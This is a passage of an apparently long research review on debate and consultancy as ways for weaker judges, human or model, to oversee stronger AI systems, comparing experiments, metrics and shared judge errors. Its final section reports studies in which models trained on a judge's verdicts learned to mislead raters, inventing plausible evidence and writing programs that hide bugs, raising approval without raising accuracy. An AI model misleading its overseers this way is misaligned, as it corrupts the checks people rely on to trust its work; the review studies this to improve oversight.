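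Kenton and colleagues tested a version of open consultancy by keeping only consultancies where the assigned answer matched the model's own. The model's own answer was right on 88% of the questions with hidden texts, 84% of those where everyone saw the same text and 71% of those with images. Judges were about equally convinced whether the consultant had chosen a right or wrong answer. Training on those verdicts would reward the model almost as much for wrong answers as for right ones.

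In *open debate*, one debater defends the answer it would have chosen and the other must argue against that answer. Judges caught many more wrong choices than in open consultancy, but they also rejected more right ones. Because the first debater was usually right, overall accuracy was not always higher, and with hidden texts it was lower. An overseer who mainly wants correct answers from a fairly reliable model might choose open consultancy, while one who mainly wants to catch the model's errors would choose open debate.

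In a comment on the study by Kenton and colleagues, Roger objected that it had not tested the original proposal, because nobody had trained the consultants to be convincing. The objection is fair, since the study shows how weak judges respond to an untrained consultant that happens to be wrong but does not show which answers a trained one would choose.

Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues object to open consultancy for another reason. In a quick test on school mathematics problems, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose to defend the right answer more than 90% of the time. A judge who believed everything it said would therefore score over 90%, and would still believe a later version that started to lie.

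Their own measure avoids this problem by asking how much belief an adviser loses by arguing for the wrong answer. They ran it on 100 of those mathematics problems. The judge was GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, and some of the debaters had a calculator that the judge lacked. Instead of the logarithms mentioned earlier, they used a version based on Brier scores, which simplifies to

$$2\,(p_T - p_F)$$

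where $p_T$ and $p_F$ are again the judge's belief in a true and a false answer. Halving their published scores gives the difference directly.

| What the judge had | $p_T - p_F$ |
|---|---|
| Debate (four versions) | 0.68 to 0.71 |
| Direct answering | 0.62 |
| One argument, no questions | 0.61 |
| Consultancy (four versions) | 0.14 to 0.18 |

For direct answering, $p_T$ and $p_F$ are the probabilities that the unaided judge gives to the true and false answers. Debate beats consultancy by more than 0.5 but direct answering by less than 0.1. Reporting only the first comparison would make debate look far more useful than it was. The judge also did much worse with consultancy than when it read a single argument without asking questions, so the researchers suspected that the conversation itself let consultants manipulate the judge. Because the test used one weak judge and 100 easy problems,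 the exact numbers matter less than the fact that debate's measured benefit depends on the baseline.

### Judges who approve two wrong answers

In *Inference-time generative debates on coding and reasoning tasks for scalable oversight* (2026), Elasky and Nakasako let every participant choose its own position. Models wrote computer programs and solved visual puzzles, then argued about their solutions. The judge could accept both solutions, one or neither. GPT-5-nano judged debates by GPT-5-mini, and Qwen3-4B judged debates by Qwen3-8B.

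Debate did worse than consultancy in 11 of 16 conditions, the same in four and better in one. Judges who saw only the solutions, without speeches, did as well or better in nearly every condition.

The failure was worst when both debaters were wrong. On programming tasks with the GPT-5 models, the judge gave the correct verdict in only 11% of those cases after a debate, compared with 62% after hearing two consultants. Elasky and Nakasako explained that a judge that sees two confident models answer each other's objections tends to conclude that at least one must be right. That assumption is safe in most other debate experiments, where one of the two answers is right, but an overseer of a real system couldn't rely on it.

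### A critic that may agree

In May 2026 the same researchers, now with Naman Goyal, reported better results from a simpler arrangement. Elasky and colleagues had one model, the *proposer*, write a solution. A second copy of that model, the *critic*, said whether it agreed, and both gave two rounds of speeches. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was right. The baseline was open consultancy, in which the proposer wrote and defended the same solution with no critic.

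The tests used 976 programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver has to infer a rule from example grids and apply it to a new grid. The judge could see the whole problem and the proposed solution, so any benefit had to come from better checking.

Plain accuracy would have been a misleading score for these judges. Suppose that a proposer gives 100 answers, of which 70 are right. One judge approves everything. Another approves 50 of the right answers and rejects 20 of the 30 wrong ones. Both are accurate 70% of the time, although only the second does any checking. The researchers therefore used *macro-F1*. For each class of answer, right or wrong, it takes

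$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{answers the judge correctly put in the class}}{\text{answers the judge put in the class} + \text{answers that belong in it}}$$

and then averages the two results. The judge who approves everything scores 0.82 for right answers and 0 for wrong ones, giving a macro-F1 of 0.41. The second judge scores 0.77 and 0.57, giving 0.67.

| Debater and judge | Task | Debater solves alone | Judge solves alone | Debate minus consultancy, macro-F1 points (95% interval) |
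|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 73.7% | 65.2% | +14.0 (10.5 to 17.8) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 62.5% | 12.5% | +14.0 (6.1 to 22.7) |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 60.5% | 28.8% | +15.7 (6.2 to 25.8) |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 67.7% | 59.0% | +1.4 (−0.9 to 3.7) |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 (−3.4 to 3.1) |

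Debate clearly helped three of the five judges, which endorsed wrong answers 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points less often and rejected right answers about as often as before. Endorsing fewer wrong answers is the more valuable improvement if the verdicts serve as training rewards, because approving a wrong answer teaches a model to repeat it. A good critic gave the judge something specific to check, such as an input that made the program fail or an example grid that did not fit the proposed rule.

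The size of the gain depends partly on the judge's instructions. A simpler prompt improved the first Qwen judge's performance after consultancy but didn't change it after debate, so the gain fell from 14.0 points to 7.3. Extra computation doesn't explain the gains on code. When the researchers gave judges a second independent consultant instead of a critic, one judge did not significantly improve and another did worse.

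A commenter who had worked on earlier debate experiments objected that macro-F1 favours judges who split their verdicts evenly, and that consultancy pushes judges towards approval. In reply, the team published plain accuracies alongside *When does debate help a weak judge?*. Debate still beat consultancy on accuracy for the three successful pairings, by 7.6 points for the pairing tested on code and about 11 for each of the two tested on puzzles, though these gains were somewhat smaller than under macro-F1.

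The same commenter argued that this is hardly debate, since the critic is free to agree and nobody has to lie. The team accepted that the format is not adversarial. The results are therefore evidence about whether a weak judge can use honest criticism from a stronger model, and much less about how a judge would handle a skilled liar.

### When a critic is worth having

Elasky and colleagues propose two conditions for debate to help:

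- the critic must be better at telling right solutions from wrong ones than a judge who sees only the solution
- the judge must check what the critic claims instead of repeating it

All three successful pairings met both conditions, and the other two met neither. The gpt-oss critic was slightly worse at classifying solutions than its judge, and the smaller Qwen critic was less than one point better. In all five pairings, the model was better at checking solutions than at writing them, so that alone wasn't enough for a pairing to succeed.

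To test the second condition, the researchers sampled correct verdicts and recorded how often the judge had worked through the problem for itself. The successful judges did so in 78–100% of cases, with or without a critic. The gpt-oss judge did so in 67–82% of cases without a critic but only 16–31% with one. For the smallest judge, Qwen3-4B, the rate fell from 61–67% without a critic to 25–53% with one. These two judges seem to have relied on the critic's opinion when they would otherwise have checked the problem themselves.

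Other results from the same team raise doubts about how independent even the successful judges were. After a debate, each scored within three macro-F1 points of its critic, about what it would have scored by copying the critic's opinion. *When does debate help a weak judge?* reports that the larger Qwen judge's recall (the share of cases in a class that it identifies) was 0.875 when the critic was right but 0.466 when the critic was wrong. Questions the critic gets wrong are probably harder, which accounts for some of that drop. Still, the post concludes that much of the benefit of debate probably comes from judges accepting a better classifier's answers without scrutiny.

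If so, the judge is only as reliable as its critic. That would be acceptable if overseers had independent reasons to trust the critic, but in the usual plan for debate, the critic is another copy of the model they are trying to check.

A further test fits this reading. When the researchers replaced the larger Qwen judge with the debaters' own model, the judge's macro-F1 after consultancy rose from 0.69 to 0.81 but stayed at about 0.83 after debate, so debate's gain over consultancy shrank from 14.0 points to 3.3. The stronger judge still did no better than the critic.

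### One objection is enough

Most of the benefit came from the critic's first message. The researchers compared full debates with a version in which the judge saw only the solution and the critic's opening opinion. For the three successful pairings, the judge reached the same verdict in both versions in 94% to 99% of cases, and macro-F1 did not differ measurably. A developer who wants one verdict per answer could therefore generate a solution, have an independent critic check it once, and give the solution and the critique to the judge.

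Kenton and colleagues had also found that one round of debate worked as well as three. This fits poorly with the original theory, in which successive rounds help by narrowing a dispute to one checkable step. These tasks may be too simple to need narrowing, since a single failing input is enough to show that a program is wrong. Untrained debaters may also be poor at using later rounds. Rebuttals might matter more for models trained to debate, but neither study tested this.

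### How far five pairings can go

Five pairings are too few to establish the two conditions, as Elasky and colleagues acknowledge. There are ten ways to choose three pairings out of five, so a property unrelated to debate would have a one in ten chance of ranking the three successful pairings at the top. The researchers examined several properties, which makes a chance match more likely. The successful pairings were also the most capable, and the two conditions always held or failed together, so the experiment can't show which of these factors matters.

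In June 2026, the team added three pairings on competition mathematics, shown here by macro-F1.

| Debater and judge, mathematics | Solution only | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.690 |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.746 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.575 |

*When does debate help a weak judge?* counts the first two as successes, for a total of five out of eight pairings. But the gpt-oss judge did just as well when it saw the solution and no speeches. Its apparent gain from debate came from avoiding the harm done by a persuasive consultant. The smallest judge did best with no speeches. Only the larger Qwen judge gained something from the debate that it couldn't get from the solution. On code and puzzles, by contrast, the successful judges beat the solution-only version by about 15 to 19 points. Open consultancy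 doesn't force the consultant to lie, but it can still be too easy a baseline to beat, because even a sincere advocate can persuade a weak judge of a wrong answer.

In all eight pairings, the critic and judge also came from the same developer. They may share blind spots, in which case a critic from another developer could raise objections the judge would otherwise miss. The researchers said they would test cross-developer pairings next.

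### Larger gaps between judge and debater

Most of these experiments pair a judge with models only somewhat stronger than itself. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to estimate what happens as the gap grows. They treated debate as a contest in which the judge wins by picking the right answer and the debaters win if the judge picks the wrong one. Each model received one Elo rating as a judge, $E_J$, and another as a debater, $E_D$. The judge's chance of success is

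$$P(\text{judge is right}) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_D - E_J)/400}}$$

A judge with the same rating as the debaters is right 50% of the time, one rated 100 points above them is right 64% of the time, and one rated 400 points below them is right 9% of the time.

These ratings describe skill at debate, so the researchers also had to relate them to general ability, which they measured using Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two chatbots' answers. Their model assumes that skill at a task stays flat until a system is capable enough to attempt it, then rises in a straight line, and levels off when further ability no longer helps.

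Thirteen models debated and judged 20 questions from each of four datasets. On three of the datasets, more capable models were better judges but no better at getting a judge to answer wrongly. On the fourth, a set of yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia articles, ability made little difference in either role. The researchers found the general pattern promising because it suggests that a good judge could resist very persuasive debaters.

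They then estimated the success of *nested* oversight, where a trusted model checks a somewhat stronger one, which then checks a stronger one still. Every step has to succeed, so two steps that each work 80% of the time succeed together 64% of the time. They estimated a 51.7% success rate for debate with the best number of steps and a total gap of 400 points in general ability. For their three other oversight games, which included finding a hidden backdoor in a program, the estimates were between 9.4% and 13.5%.

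Debate has a higher success rate than those games mostly because a judge who guesses between two answers is right half the time, whereas random play almost never wins the other games. The 51.7% estimate for debate is barely above chance, and success in all four games generally falls as the gap widens. The estimate is also an extrapolation, because the strongest and weakest models in the study were only 274 points apart.

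Judging ability mattered more in this study than in the later one by Elasky and colleagues, where a stronger judge did no better after a debate. This may be because Engels and colleagues assigned the debaters opposing answers, so the judge had to work out which side to believe, while judges in the later study could do well by agreeing with a critic that was sincere and usually right. A weak judge facing a dishonest stronger model is in the same position as the judges in the study by Engels and colleagues. That study found that stronger debaters fool judges no more often than weaker ones, but its models were only prompted to argue. The finding may not hold for models that learn from a judge's verdicts, as in the 2026 training runs by Kenton, Janzer and colleagues.

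## Human and model judges compared on the same questions

Whether a weak model can stand in for a lay judge depends on which is more accurate after a debate, which gains more from it, and whether they make the same mistakes. Two teams have put the same questions to both kinds of judge, and their conclusions seem to conflict. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, model judges did as well as people or better. Carro and colleagues concluded that debate corrects people's judgements but mostly fails to correct those of weaker models.

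### Imitating the COVID-19 judges

Rahman and colleagues used GPT-4o to simulate the people who had judged their COVID-19 debates. Each persona included a real judge's age, gender, education, income, religion, politics and type of home town, followed by that judge's yes-or-no answers to questions such as whether masks protect against the virus. In one version, the debaters also saw the persona and could tailor their arguments to it. GPT-4o and the small open model Qwen2.5-7B also judged without personas. GPT-4o was the debater throughout, so Qwen2.5-7B was the only model judge weaker than the debaters.

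| Judge | Right after debate |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o with a persona that the debaters can see | 78.5% |
| GPT-4o with a persona that the debaters can't see | 77.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, no persona | 70.7% |
| People | 70.1% |
| GPT-4o, no persona | 69.8% |

All five kinds of judge were more accurate after debate than after consultancy, and the gap was largest for Qwen2.5-7B, at 19 points. Showing the persona to the debaters made almost no difference, perhaps because both sides could exploit it.

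The personas seem to add almost nine points, but the judges with personas also had stricter instructions. They had to count evidence as verified only if it came with a web address, challenge claims without citations, and notice when a debater repeated old evidence. Ordinary judges were asked to consider how well the debaters used their sources, but weren't given those rules. The improvement may therefore come from the stricter instructions, and testing them without a persona would show whether it does.

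These figures also don't measure how much the models learned from the debates, because GPT-4o may have already known many of the facts. Rahman and colleagues compared models' verdicts with their unaided answers on claims about COVID-19 and climate change. They single out Qwen2.5-7B for sometimes doing better after a debate than alone, which suggests that debate often did not beat direct answering. On both subjects, a consultant who argued for the truth helped the models more than a debate did, but one who argued for a falsehood made them much less accurate. Debate was the safer format, especially for Qwen2.5-7B on climate claims. GPT-4o's accuracy depended more on whether the honest debater spoke first.

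### How often the model agrees with the person

A model that stands in for human judges in experiments should reach the same verdicts they do, including the wrong ones. After debates, GPT-4o agreed with the human judge 67.9% of the time without a persona and 66.1% with the matching persona. Personas raised agreement only in consultancy, from 52.2% to 64.7%.

Rahman and colleagues tested these rates against 50%, but that is too low a bar. Two judges who are usually right will often agree even if their mistakes have nothing to do with each other. With accuracies of 70.1% and 69.8%, the expected rate is

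$$0.701 \times 0.698 + 0.299 \times 0.302 \approx 0.58$$

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measure how similar two models are in a way that corrects for this. For verdicts between two options, their measure reduces to

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

where $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the observed rate of agreement and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the rate that the two accuracies alone would produce. It is 1 for judges who always agree and 0 for judges whose mistakes are unrelated. Applied to the COVID-19 debates, it gives about 0.24 for plain GPT-4o and about 0.12 for GPT-4o with a persona. The persona judge was more accurate but, if anything, less like the person it was imitating.

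The same figures show roughly how many mistakes people and the models shared. People were wrong in 30% of debates. Both people and plain GPT-4o were wrong in about 14%, so plain GPT-4o shared just under half of people's mistakes. The persona version shared about 30% of people's mistakes. These estimates assume that the published accuracies hold for the claims on which the researchers measured agreement. An argument that misleads people would therefore fail to mislead each of these models more often than not.

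People also disagree with one another, so the natural ceiling on a model's agreement with a person is the rate at which two people with similar backgrounds agree about the same debate. Elasky and colleagues cite a much higher figure for models from a different task, in which Zheng and others found that strong model judges matched human preferences more than 80% of the time. The same work found that the models favoured longer answers, answers in certain positions and their own writing.

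### The same debates about little-known science

Carro and colleagues had eight models judge their debates about scientific and technological developments. The models followed the same procedure as the human judges, except that they judged each debate twice, with the order of the arguments swapped the second time. The first row of the table combines results from the 324 people who read debates alone and answered the same question before and after reading.

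| Judge | Right before | Right after | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 48.5% | 58.6% | 58 of 167 (35%) | 25 of 157 (16%) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | 6 of 14 (43%) | 0 of 184 (0%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | 10 of 16 (63%) | 11 of 180 (6%) |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% | 13 of 30 (43%) | 2 of 168 (1%) |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% | 8 of 27 (30%) | 11 of 171 (6%) |
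| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% | 5 of 28 (18%) | 17 of 162 (10%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74.4% | 62.8% | – | – |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68.2% | 58.6% | – | – |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | – | – |

After debate, all five commercial models were at least 20 percentage points more accurate than people. Llama and Qwen were about as accurate as people, and Gemma was slightly below chance. Only GPT-5.2 improved significantly (p = .044), and this is weak evidence because its 198 judgements covered only 99 questions. Gemma's accuracy fell significantly, while Claude Sonnet 4's decline was not significant (p = .068). Claude Sonnet 4 also became less accurate after consultancy, falling from 84.4% to 76.6%, so debate gave it no clear advantage over a single adviser.

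### Why debate did less for the models

Most of the commercial models had little room to improve. Gemini 3 Flash got 14 of its 198 first answers wrong, so it could gain at most about seven percentage points. Changing answers at random would also lower the accuracy of a judge who starts near 90%, but on average it would not hurt one who starts near 50%.

The last two columns of the table allow a fairer comparison because they show how often each judge corrected wrong answers and abandoned right ones. At those rates, and starting with 48.5% right as people did, Gemini 2.5 Pro would have finished at 78%, Gemini 3 Flash at 71%, GPT-5.2 at 70%, GPT-4o at 61% and Claude Sonnet 4 at 53%, against 59% for people. Much of the apparent human advantage over commercial models therefore disappears once the starting points match. Claude Sonnet 4 is the exception because it corrected wrong answers at only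 half the human rate. These estimates come from very few mistakes, however, and the questions that a strong model gets wrong may differ from those that confuse people.

The models started high, probably because their training data included the facts. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks. The hidden-story experiments by Khan and colleagues support this. Neither people nor GPT-4-Turbo could have known much about those stories, and both did 28 points better with debate than with the question alone. But prior knowledge can't explain why some models got worse, because a judge who already knows the answer should find it easier to resist a false argument.

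The change in instructions also complicates these comparisons. Before the debate, the judge only had to say which statement was correct. Afterwards, it had to think step by step and explain its reasoning before answering. Some of GPT-5.2's improvement may therefore come from thinking for longer. Asking the models again with the second set of instructions but no debate would show how much.

For the small open models, most of the harm to accuracy came from the order of the arguments. Llama was right 83.3% of the time when the honest side came first and 42.4% when it came second. For Gemma, the figures were 67.7% and 27.3%. Both models therefore sided with whichever debater they read first about 70% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4 showed no significant order effect in a related test. Anyone who uses a small model as a judge can run every debate in both orders and discard the verdicts that change.

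Carro and colleagues also tentatively suggest that debate works best when the gap in ability between judge and debaters is neither too small nor too large. Kenton and colleagues had found a similar pattern when judges and debaters saw the same text. On this account, Claude Sonnet 4 was too close to the debaters, the small models were too far behind, and GPT-5.2 was in between. People are hard to fit into this account because they benefited from debate, even though Carro and colleagues presume that the gap was largest for them. A large gap therefore can't be enough to make debate fail. To test the idea properly, researchers would need to have several sizes of one model judge the same debates, on questions that none of them could answer alone.

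Kenton and colleagues raised the more practical possibility that models have been trained extensively to answer questions directly but very little to judge debates. If so, training them to judge debates might remove some of their weakness as judges.

### Beliefs that come from a prompt

Carro and colleagues wanted model judges to start with false beliefs as often as people did, so they assigned each judge a belief in the prompt. Half the judges received a true general belief about the topic and half the opposite. This lowered average accuracy before the debate to between 50% and 54%, leaving enough room to improve.

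| Judge | True belief: before | True belief: after | False belief: before | False belief: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (their own beliefs) | 65% | 70% | 28% | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97.0% | 100% | 3.5% | 20.2% |
| GPT-4o | 89.9% | 94.9% | 17.7% | 26.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 99.0% | 100% | 6.1% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.4% | 99.5% | 16.7% | 5.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 91.4% | 93.4% | 13.1% | 8.1% |

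Averaged over true and false beliefs, Gemini 2.5 Pro gained ten points and GPT-4o seven, both statistically significant. The other three barely changed on average, but GPT-5.2 became almost perfect with a true belief and much worse with a false one.

This is better explained by the judge's instructions than by stubbornness. Without an assigned belief, GPT-5.2 was right 90.4% of the time after the same debates. When it was assigned one, the prompt instructed it to "respond authentically from this perspective" and ignore its general knowledge, though it could change its mind if the debate gave strong enough reasons. Each debater had to argue from one of the two general beliefs, so a judge with a false belief heard one side that agreed with it completely. A model that follows its instructions closely will side with that debater. Carro and colleagues accept that some of the results may reflect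 how models handle conflicting instructions.

Models also stuck to their assigned beliefs more closely than people stuck to their real ones. People's answers to the specific question matched their general belief 67% of the time before the debate, while the models' answers matched the assigned belief 87% of the time. In panels of models, judges were 4 to 13 points more confident in answers that fitted the assigned belief, so those with false beliefs were less confident when they were right than when they were wrong. Discarding unsure verdicts improved accuracy for people, but for these models it would remove the right answers first.

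The researchers tried stronger methods on the three small models. One added a description of a person to the prompt. Another, called persona capping, altered the model's internal activity to keep it close to a pattern associated with a character, such as a scientist or someone afraid of flying. With capping alone, answers matched the intended belief 58% of the time, compared with 76% with the belief prompt. Capping also seems to have damaged Gemma's knowledge, since even with a true belief Gemma did worse than it had with no belief. Debate did not significantly improve any small model under any of these methods. Qwen did especially badly. With all three methods combined and a false belief, its accuracy fell from 30.7% to 4.1%, and it never switched from a wrong answer to a right one.

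The personas and prompts differed in ways that help explain why personas seemed to help in the COVID-19 study and hurt in the science study. A COVID-19 persona held general opinions that often had little to do with the claim under debate. For example, someone who distrusts masks has no reason to believe or doubt that men develop more antibodies than women. In the science study, the assigned belief nearly dictated the answer, because a judge who thinks that no reliable supersonic aircraft exists can hardly accept that the United States banned supersonic airliners. The COVID-19 prompt also let the judge use what it knew and added rules for checking evidence, while the science prompt ruled out general knowledge. The two results are compatible, but neither shows that a model given a persona judges as the real person would. The agreement rates in the COVID-19 study come closest to testing this,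 and personas did not raise them in debate.

### Panels of models

Carro and colleagues also put models on panels of three or seven judges. Some panels used only copies of Claude Sonnet 4. The mixed panels drew on five models and gave each judge a random demographic persona. Every judge had an assigned belief, and each panel was split as narrowly as possible (two to one or four to three). The majority held true beliefs on half the panels.

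| Panel | Before debate | After debate | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 copies, majority vote | 50.5% | 53.8% | – |
| 7 copies, majority vote | 52.5% | 56.3% | – |
| 3 copies, discussion | 51.1% | 50.5% | 50.0% |
| 7 copies, discussion | 50.5% | 50.9% | 48.1% |
| 3 mixed judges, discussion | 59.9% | 59.5% | 63.1% |
| 7 mixed judges, discussion | 61.3% | 58.3% | 64.3% |

(The rows for voting show how often the panel was right, and the others show how often its members were.)

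Panels of seven were not significantly more accurate than panels of three, but the design made any benefit of size hard to detect. After the debate, three-judge votes were right 95.5% of the time when most members had a true belief and 12.1% when most had a false one. The vote mostly matched the majority belief that the experimenters had set up, and panels of seven had the same kind of majority. These results are therefore weak evidence about larger panels of ordinary model judges, which would keep their existing beliefs.

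Discussion significantly improved only the mixed panels of seven, by six points. In panels of copies, judges tended to give in to the majority. In panels of three that didn't have to agree, judges in the minority after the debate changed their answers 25.1% of the time, compared with 8.2% for those in the majority. Minority judges who were right switched to the wrong answer 25.8% of the time, while those who were wrong switched to the right answer 17.7% of the time, though chance could explain the difference. In the mixed panels of seven, those rates were 11.1% and 27.8%, which clearly favored the right answer.

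The improvement may have come from mixing different models or from the personas, and the experiment can't separate the two. In the mixed panels, judges who had false beliefs followed those beliefs less closely, so more of them began with the right answer and could argue for it. The researchers did not test voting in mixed panels, which would have been the most direct test of the diverse juries that Voudouris, Witte and Akata proposed.

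Forcing panels of three copies to agree lowered accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%, a significant drop. But the researchers marked a panel wrong if it failed to agree, which happened about 4% of the time. Up to 16 of the 24 panels that lost a right answer may have reached no decision. An overseer could treat those cases as a warning and send them to a person.

*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports that panels of model judges usually do better than single judges, but that discussion between them often makes their judgments worse. In the rooms where a person deliberated with two models, the models lost most of what they had gained from the debate. Those with a true belief rose from 83.7% to 98.8% after the debate, then fell to 88.4% after the discussion. A cautious overseer would collect independent votes from different models and skip the discussion.

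### Mistakes that models share

Several studies suggest that different models often make the same mistakes. Goel and colleagues asked nine models to mark other models' written answers without an answer key. All nine gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers adjusted for the accuracy of the models being marked. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers by its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct and 67% of those by Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama scored higher on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51%, compared with 41% for Qwen2.5-7B).

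Favouritism of this kind should matter less in a debate between two copies of one model, since the judge resembles both sides equally. Shared errors are more dangerous, because if the judge and the honest debater both treat the same false claim as true, it will go unchallenged.

Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models with others of similar ability from different developers, and found that more capable models made more similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports the same trend, and more similar mistakes among models that share a developer or base architecture. If this trend continues, replacing judges with more capable models may make it more likely that when one judge errs, the others do too.

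Choosing judges from different developers sounds like the obvious remedy. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, show why it may achieve little. Suppose that two models accept a share $p_1$ and $p_2$ of the false claims they see, and let $\rho$ be the correlation between their errors. The share of false claims that both accept is

$$p_1 p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

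If two model judges each accept 25% of false claims and their errors have a correlation of 0.36, 13% of false claims are accepted by both. Replacing one of them with a model from another family might lower the correlation to 0.26. But if the new model accepts 31% of false claims, the share accepted by both is still 13%, because the new model's extra mistakes offset the lower correlation.

Gorbett and colleagues found much the same in tests on 15 open models. They trained simple classifiers, called probes, to read each model's verdict from its internal activity. With one type of probe, pairing models from different families lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. Picking accurate judges mattered at least as much as picking unrelated ones. They also cite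 Kohli's finding that nine leading model judges together provided only about as much information as two independent votes.

In the COVID-19 debates, the agreement rates imply a correlation of about 0.24 between the errors of people and those of plain GPT-4o. Gorbett and colleagues found a similar correlation, 0.25, between the written verdicts of pairs of models. The tasks are too different for a precise comparison, and a misleading debate may fool both people and models. Adding a person to a panel of models is probably still worthwhile, but it doesn't guarantee an independent check.

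### Training a model to judge as people do

The judges in both comparison studies were general-purpose models, and neither team trained them on people's verdicts. Michael and colleagues had proposed such training in 2023. Their plan was to recruit skilled people who weren't experts on the questions, train them to give well-calibrated probabilities, and have them judge debates on many subjects. An AI judge would then learn to predict those probabilities, the correct answers, or a mixture of the two. Kenton and colleagues also named training judges and comparing them with people as next steps. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* describes a model trained specifically as a calibrated judge.

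The two training targets that Michael and colleagues mention serve different purposes. A model trained to predict correct answers should become a better overseer, but it will also stop making some of the mistakes that people make, so it would be a poor guide to how people would respond to a new debate format. A model trained to predict people's probabilities would copy their mistakes, which is useful in an experiment but harmful in an overseer. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* reports that judges trained on human preferences are mostly more robust than general-purpose models, but it also gives examples of human biases in those judges' training data.

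A model that imitates human judges well would also go out of date, because it learns how people respond to current debaters, and stronger debaters will use arguments that those people never saw. Michael and colleagues therefore wanted human judges to keep giving new verdicts as the debaters improved and the questions moved into new fields.

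## What happens when models are trained to win the judge's verdict

Almost all the judges described so far faced debaters that had never trained on their verdicts. Training the debaters can make a good judge unreliable without changing the judge. Suppose a model gets half its answers right, and its wrong answers come in ten equally common kinds. The judge accepts every right answer and rejects nine of the ten wrong kinds, so its verdicts are correct 95% of the time. Training rewards the model for any answer the judge accepts. The model can get more reward by getting more answers right, but on hard questions it may be easier to replace the nine rejected kinds with the tenth. If all its wrong answers become the tenth kind and it still gets half its answers right, the judge is correct only 50% of the time, although it would still score 95% on the original answers.

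Researchers have now seen judge hacking of this kind with human raters and with model judges.

### Human raters with a time limit

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) looked for this effect in people. They trained one small model to answer questions about the QuALITY stories and defend its answers, and another to write programs. Because people are too slow to score every answer during training, the researchers used automatic rewards instead. For the stories, they tried two reward models, one trained on the verdicts of Khan and colleagues' judges and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena. They rewarded the programming model when its program passed the two simplest tests available, because people in a pilot had checked programs with two or three simple tests of their own.

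Human raters then judged answers from before and after training, without knowing which were which. Thirty-five freelancers had three minutes for each story question, with the story in front of them. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes for each program and could run it. Each task had 250 questions.

| Task and source of reward | Wrong answers approved, before | Wrong answers approved, after | Raters' error rate, before | Raters' error rate, after |
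|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, verdicts on similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Stories, Chatbot Arena votes | 46.7% | 70.2% | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | 31.3% | 45.7% |

The share of answers that raters approved rose by 6 to 14 percentage points after training, but the answers were barely more correct. In the first row, raters ended up wrong more than half the time.

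The trained story model invented more plausible evidence, contradicted itself less often and made subtler reasoning errors. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read and avoided the obvious bugs that raters look for first. One of its wrong programs passed every test the raters wrote but only 27% of the full set. The earlier model's program for the same problem passed 58% of the full set, but its clear structure let raters find the mistake.

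Training models on the true answers instead made them more accurate, and they misled people far less often when they were wrong. The problem therefore came from the imperfect reward, not from reinforcement learning itself.

More time would probably have helped the raters. Reading one of these stories takes about half an hour, so a rater with three minutes has to rely on the model's own quotations. But a lack of time can't be the whole explanation. The programmers used a little over nine of their ten minutes on average, and they made more mistakes about the trained model's programs despite spending slightly longer on them.

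### The same failure with model judges

In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) trained small Qwen3 models on school mathematics problems. Each model judged its own answers, and its verdicts were used as the reward. The models had to answer without writing out their reasoning, which kept their accuracy at about 20%. Training raised the share of answers the judge accepted from 72% to 94%, but accuracy did not change.

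The gap between the judge's acceptance rate and the true accuracy can never exceed the share of answers that are wrong. It can be up to 80 percentage points for a model that is right 20% of the time, but only 10 for one that is right 90% of the time. When Zhou let the models reason in writing, accuracy was around 84% and the gap after training was about 9 points. Judge hacking is therefore most dangerous on tasks the model mostly fails, which are also the tasks where an overseer most needs a reliable verdict.

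The misleading answers also worked on judges that were not used in the training. Models from other developers and larger Qwen models all accepted more wrong answers than before. A panel of three models from different developers, which accepted an answer only if all three agreed, accepted 44% of wrong answers before training and 65% afterwards, averaged over three runs. Training against the whole panel's verdict didn't solve the problem either.

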